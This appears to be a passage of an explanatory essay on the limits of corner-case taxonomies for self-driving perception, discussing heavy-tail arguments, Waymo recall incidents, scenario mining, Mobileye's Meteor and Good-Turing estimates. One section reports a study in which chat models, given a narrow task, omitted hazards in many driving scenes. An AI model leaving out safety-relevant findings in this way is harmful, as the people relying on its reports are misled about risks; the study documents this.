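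The 78% unsafe rate isn't the share of hazards that a car with this planner would hit, because the test uses a path planned at a single moment, whereas a moving car keeps replanning and might brake a second later. The 3,181 pairs also come from at most 850 scenes, so they aren't fully independent, and the mix of hazards reflects what the editor could insert rather than what occurs on roads. The results are strong evidence of a weakness, but they can't give the failure rate per kilometre that a safety argument under ISO 21448 might need.

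Luo and colleagues also tried giving the taxonomy to the driving software. A vision-language model compared each scene with the list of risks and wrote a short warning, which a second model used to choose between five strategies, such as slowing down or stopping. With the warnings, the second model chose an acceptable strategy in 70.7% of cases, up from 51.9%, and one that was not cautious enough in 29.2%, down from 45.5%. The gain may come from the list of risks or from having another model analyze the scene first. Testing warnings written without the list would help show which.

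## Can a taxonomy cover cases nobody has imagined?

A team can test every category in its taxonomy and still miss an event that causes a crash. Experts fill the categories with cases they remember, have read about or would find difficult themselves, so a taxonomy with examples in every category may only show that they could think of no more. It shows which of its categories lack examples, but not which categories are missing.

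Schmidt and colleagues raise this objection against specifying scenarios by hand. They argue that to write down a scenario, an expert has to make exact assumptions about what can happen on open roads, which nobody can do. They concede that the standard levels cover "most eventualities", from sensor faults to the arrangement of road users.

Breitenstein and colleagues, who wrote the best-known list of examples, warn that a detector trained on selected corner cases may focus on those and turn "a blind eye" to unknown ones. At the object level, they call this self-defeating because the aim is to find things nobody has listed. At the domain level, a method trained with examples of one new domain may do worse on the next. At the scenario level, they fear that training samples could bias the network towards the events in those samples.

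### The heavy tail

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates the objection with numbers. If a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, its developers should see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing. How much fixing them helps depends on how many different types of surprise there are.

| | Few types | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
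| Frequency of each type | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Types met in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all only once |
| Result of fixing every type met | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

In the right-hand column, the developers fix almost 1,000 problems, but the car is barely safer. Each remaining type of problem is so rare that it will probably never turn up in testing, but together they cause nearly all the danger. Koopman argues that closed test tracks and simulators don't solve this, because they only test things someone has thought of.

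Koopman initially suggested, with a question mark, that real roads have such a heavy tail. By 2026, he was calling the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes and didn't expect developers to solve the training problem in the foreseeable future.

### A place in the table or a test

"Coverage" can mean that a taxonomy has a category for a case, or that developers have data and tests for it. Suppose an escaped alpaca stands in the road. Perhaps no published list mentions alpacas, but if the training images contain none, the alpaca is a single-point anomaly. That category is defined by what is missing from the training data, so it includes every unfamiliar object, even kinds that nobody has invented yet.

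This kind of coverage is easy to achieve, since a category labelled "other" would also provide it. Classifying an alpaca as a "single-point anomaly" doesn't provide pictures of alpacas, information about how they move or a test. A team that has tested the car with bears can mark the category as tested, but it has evidence about alpacas only if the results for bears also apply to them.

Developers can still test a detector indirectly for this category. They can train it on ordinary traffic alone, then test it on kinds of objects that were absent from training, replacing those objects regularly, as the Fishyscapes team did with one of its test sets. If the detector finds most of the objects in batch after batch, developers have some reason to expect that it would find the alpaca. This assumes that the test objects are a fair sample of unfamiliar things, which they may not be, because people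 choose them.

Developers can do the same for domain shifts by keeping whole countries or kinds of weather out of the training data. Scenarios are harder, because developers can't stage a manoeuvre that nobody has thought of.

### Failures that look ordinary

Some failures may not fit anywhere in the taxonomy. In Koopman's examples from 2018, perception software missed a person next to a light pole and mistook a lane marking for something else. The person beside the pole fits none of the five levels, because a person is a familiar object, the location and number are normal, and nothing unusual happens over time. The same is true of the people in yellow clothing whom another early system had trouble detecting.

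The method layer in the extended taxonomy can include these failures, just as the object level can include the alpaca, but it doesn't indicate beforehand that poles might matter. The density definition doesn't help much either, because people and poles are both common in training images. Developers have to run the model and look for its errors, as the A-Eye team did by letting people drive from the model's output.

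Combinations of ordinary things cause a different problem. Koopman compares two scenes with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. In one, the sign is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian rests a hand on the pole. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds the sign, and the car has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent training set contains all three elements, so a list of objects wouldn't reveal a gap. The difference that matters may be whether the pole touches the ground, and the construction site that would explain the scene may be out of sight around a corner.

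When a scene combines corner cases from different levels, such as lost cargo in fog, the taxonomy has a label for each part but doesn't indicate which combinations are worth testing.

### Four robotaxi incidents

Recent incidents give a rough idea of whether missing categories are the main problem in practice. All four below involve the robotaxi company Waymo.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected flooding on the road but continued at a lower speed, and the water swept it into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). The speed limit there was 40 mph, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. On faster roads, Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane, according to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo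 recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

A flood could count as a domain shift, because heavy rain changes the whole image, or as a contextual anomaly, because water is in an unusual place. The car would probably have passed a perception test under either heading. Its behaviour failed, so a useful test would have checked, at several speed limits, whether the car stopped.

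Waymo identified at least 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May. The software may have failed to detect the closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards (The American Bazaar, *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*, 2026). Waymo's recall affects up to 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, recall letter, 2026).

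Roadworks with many extra signs are one of the 2021 examples of a collective anomaly. That entry might have led a team to test whether the network recognises the signs, which addresses the first cause. The second cause is a conflict between two goals, which a taxonomy of visual perception doesn't cover. A test for this conflict would have needed a closed lane and another hazard at the same time.

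Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes a series of incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. They began in Atlanta in September 2025 and continued after a supposed fix in November and a recall on December 10. According to Waymo, a car could yield to a bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. This sounds like a behaviour failure, although the software may also have misjudged the state of the lights. A remote assistant, a person who helps the car from a distance, triggered one illegal pass in Austin on January 12, 2026. Koopman says the question at issue was whether this was a school bus with active signals.

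A stopped school bus is a familiar object in a usual place, and its closest type is probably the risky scenario. That type is broad enough to include overtaking a cyclist, so it wouldn't have led a team to consider stop arms. The experts' experience matters here, because the 2021 list came from Germany, where school buses don't have stop arms.

Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* quotes an account of a child who ran towards a school from behind a double-parked SUV and was hit by a Waymo car. This is almost the same event as a person stepping out from behind a trailer, a standard example of an anomalous scenario. Better object recognition may not have helped while the SUV hid the child, but the category would have prompted a useful test of whether the car slows down in advance near a school with double-parked vehicles.

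Lack of imagination doesn't explain most of these incidents. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released before both 2026 recalls. Its search criteria include flooded roads, route changes due to construction closures, and occluded pedestrians, but don't mention school buses by name. A published dataset doesn't show how Waymo tests its production software, but people at the company had clearly thought of flooded roads before a car drove onto one.

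Four incidents can't settle the question, and they aren't a random sample. Regulators and reporters notice events that people recognise as failures, but if a network misses someone beside a pole and the car happens to pass at a safe distance, there may be no recall. It is also easier to find a category for an event after it has happened. Some evidence also suggests the opposite conclusion. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting new and unexpected situations as the service spreads to more cities.

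### Taking categories from recordings

One reply to the objection is to start with recordings instead of experts' memories. Waymo's dataset partly does this, with 4,021 driving segments in 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, "spotlight" and "others".

The recordings are real, but people wrote most of the search rules. The rules for cyclists, for instance, cover groups of cyclists and cyclists who lose control nearby. Software applies such rules to automatic labels for objects, their movements and the map. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then kept about 30% of this material, so Xu and colleagues put the frequency of their scenarios at 0.03%. That figure measures how often driving meets their criteria, and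 an event that no rule describes stays in the 99.9% that the search did not select.

"Spotlight" is more flexible, because a language model searches the database for particular unusual objects, but someone still has to decide which objects to search for. Cases nobody has imagined would most naturally go in "Others", the only category for which Xu and colleagues list no search criteria.

The dataset tests behaviour. For each critical moment, raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a planner's path gets the same score as a rated path if the two stay close together. The score falls quickly with distance, but never below 4. If stopping before a flood scores 10 and a planner gets the minimum for driving into the water, its average over the 1,505 test segments falls by only 0.004. A separate score for each category would show the failure more clearly, although floods share a category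 with animals and large boxes.

#### Categories from descriptions

In *Impromptu VLA*, Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025) derived the categories later in the process. They worked in four steps, starting with more than two million short clips from eight public datasets.

1. A vision-language model described about 10% of the clips freely, without a list of labels.
2. A model sorted the descriptions into conventional and unconventional. The team adjusted its instructions until it largely agreed with two people who had labelled about 1,000 descriptions.
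3. Software grouped similar unconventional scenes, which produced clusters such as "animals on road" and "temporary road work".
4. The team merged the clusters into four categories: roads with unclear boundaries, temporary changes to traffic rules, unconventional moving obstacles, and challenging road conditions.

They then used the categories to select about 80,000 clips, and people checked the results. On 200 test images, the model's labels agreed well with the experts' labels for three categories. The fourth, unclear boundaries, was too rare in that sample to score.

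This process could turn up a category that no expert would have proposed. But people still decided what counts as unconventional, how far to merge the clusters and which labels to accept. The team also kept a feature only if it persisted across several neighbouring clips, which removes false alarms but could also remove an unusual event that lasts only a second. The final scheme has no place for a dead pixel, although the expert-made taxonomy does. Categories taken from recordings also miss whatever the recordings don't contain.

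#### Categories from failures

Meteor, a tool from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts from a model's errors. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that more data alone won't be enough. If a model's error shrinks with the tenth root of the amount of data, cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

They give the example of a fallen motorcyclist who lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. If this occurs in one of ten million clips, a model that always fails on it has almost the same average error as one that never does. Meteor therefore looks for the worst scenario instead of the average:

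min_θ max_s E_{(x, y) ∼ G(s)} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here *s* is a scenario described in words, and G(s) produces variations of it, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. The loss ℓ measures the error of the model f_θ. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that loss.

In one example, Meteor generated the hypothesis that a model gives too little weight to the visible parts of a person whose head or legs are hidden. It then searched Mobileye's recordings for images matching phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does significantly worse than average on the retrieved images, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and sends samples for training. If there is too little real footage, a generative model creates more.

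This is the best approach so far to failures that look ordinary, because nobody has to consider a scene strange before Meteor examines it. A person beside a light pole could become a category if the model kept missing such people. But Meteor analyses failures on the training set, so that set must already contain a correctly labelled example. Meteor also has to put the failure into words, since Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that it can name. They don't report how many failures Meteor has found or how much safer the retrained models are.

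#### When the question is too narrow

Language models do much of the sorting in these projects, and the way people instruct them may bring the problem back. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose chat models mention hazards outside their assigned task. Shin wrote 36 short driving scenes, each pairing one of six descriptions of a vehicle ahead with one of six hazards, such as a child entering the road.

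| Instruction | Scenes in which the model reported the hazard |
|---|---|
| Report all hazards | About 100% |
| Report the lead vehicle's status | 58% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Report only the lead vehicle and mention nothing else | 8% to 33% |

The last row mostly shows that the models followed the instruction, which forbade any mention of the hazard. The middle row is more worrying because the models were free to add a warning. In radiology scenes, where the hazards were less striking, the same kind of instruction reduced reporting to between 8% and 53%.

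The experiment used text descriptions, so it did not directly test a car's perception, but it is relevant to how developers search recordings. If they ask a model only whether a clip shows one of 11 categories, it may leave out a hazard it would have mentioned in a free description. Asking for the description first, as Chi and colleagues did, reduces that risk. Shin also had a second model check reports on 24 radiology scenes for omissions. The second model recovered every missing finding and raised a false alarm in 12% of matched scenes that had no missing finding.

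### How far does a fix carry?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable", while Koopman calls it practically infinite. They can both be right if Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are counting classes and Koopman is counting individual cases. "Debris on the road" is one class, but it contains an endless number of objects, positions and lighting conditions. A taxonomy can therefore always be short if its classes are broad enough. It is harder to know whether fixing a system's failures on some members of a class also fixes its failures on the others.

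Suppose Koopman's 100,000 surprises fall into 100 equally common classes of 1,000. Each class turns up about ten times in a billion miles, so the developers will almost certainly encounter every class. If their fixes remove a share *g* of each class, the car then drives about 1/(1 − *g*) million miles between surprises.

| Share of each class that the fixes remove | Miles between surprises |
|---|---|
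| 0% | 1 million |
| 50% | 2 million |
| 90% | 10 million |
| 99% | 100 million |

If transfer is good, a taxonomy could therefore help with cases that nobody has imagined individually. Koopman seems to accept this principle. The abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Safe Autonomy, 2018) states that using road data to hypothesize classes of unusual situations will help, although a heavy tail could still defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

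There is little evidence on the size of *g*. The school bus case is discouraging because the November fix didn't end the illegal passes, even within one narrow class. Koopman speculates that it can be hard to correct an unwanted behavior in software that learns the whole driving task from data.

Chi and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained a small model on their four categories and then on nuScenes. In simulated near-crashes, it collided 65.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model trained on nuScenes alone. Collisions with stationary objects rose from 68% to 70%. The model trained on both also had far more training data, so the overall improvement may have little to do with the categories.

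### Estimating the unseen

Developers can't list the types they have never seen, but they can estimate how often such types will appear. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a team has recorded N anomalies, and n₁ types occur exactly once among them, then

P(the next anomaly is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

If a fleet has recorded 20,000 anomalies and 40 types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type is 40 / 20,000, or 0.2%. This works because removing each anomaly in turn would leave its type missing from the other 19,999 in exactly 40 cases. The next anomaly's type should be missing from the existing collection about as often.

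If the fleet encounters an anomaly every 50 kilometres, it should encounter a new type about every 25,000 kilometres. For a large fleet, that could be several times a day.

The same formula can distinguish between Koopman's two cases. If there were 100 equally common types, a team that had recorded 1,000 surprises would have seen almost every type more than once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be 99%. Whether the tail is heavy is therefore partly an empirical question, which a company with enough labelled incidents could investigate.

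The estimate depends on several assumptions.

- The recorded anomalies and the next one must come from the same conditions, and the anomalies must be independent. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a snowy city should expect more new types than its old recordings suggest.
- The types must be consistent. If the team merges its 40 rare animals into an existing type called "animal", the estimate drops from 0.2% to zero, although the roads haven't changed.
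- The recording system must notice the anomalies. If the network confidently labels a crate "road" and nothing else reveals the mistake, the crate is not among the 20,000. The estimate covers only new types that the system would record.

The result also gives only the frequency of new types, which could be as harmless as a parade float or as dangerous as a collapsed bridge. A safety argument under ISO 21448 would need an estimate of their severity to assess risk.

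### Responding without a category

A car can sometimes respond safely to something without knowing what it is. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. The company's approach includes simulations in which other vehicles react to the car, exposing it to interactions missing from the recordings. It also includes a separate onboard safety system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This system can reject a path that would hit an obstacle nobody has a name for, provided that the sensors detect it.

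Koopman puts more hope in remote assistants, because people can often cope with situations they have never met. The car must request help in time, but machine learning tends to be overconfident on the inputs it handles badly. The assistant then needs enough information, time and control to solve the problem, and can still make a mistake. In San Antonio, the software had detected the flood and slowed down, which is a sensible first response to something strange, but it kept driving. In Austin, the car passed the school bus even though a person was involved.
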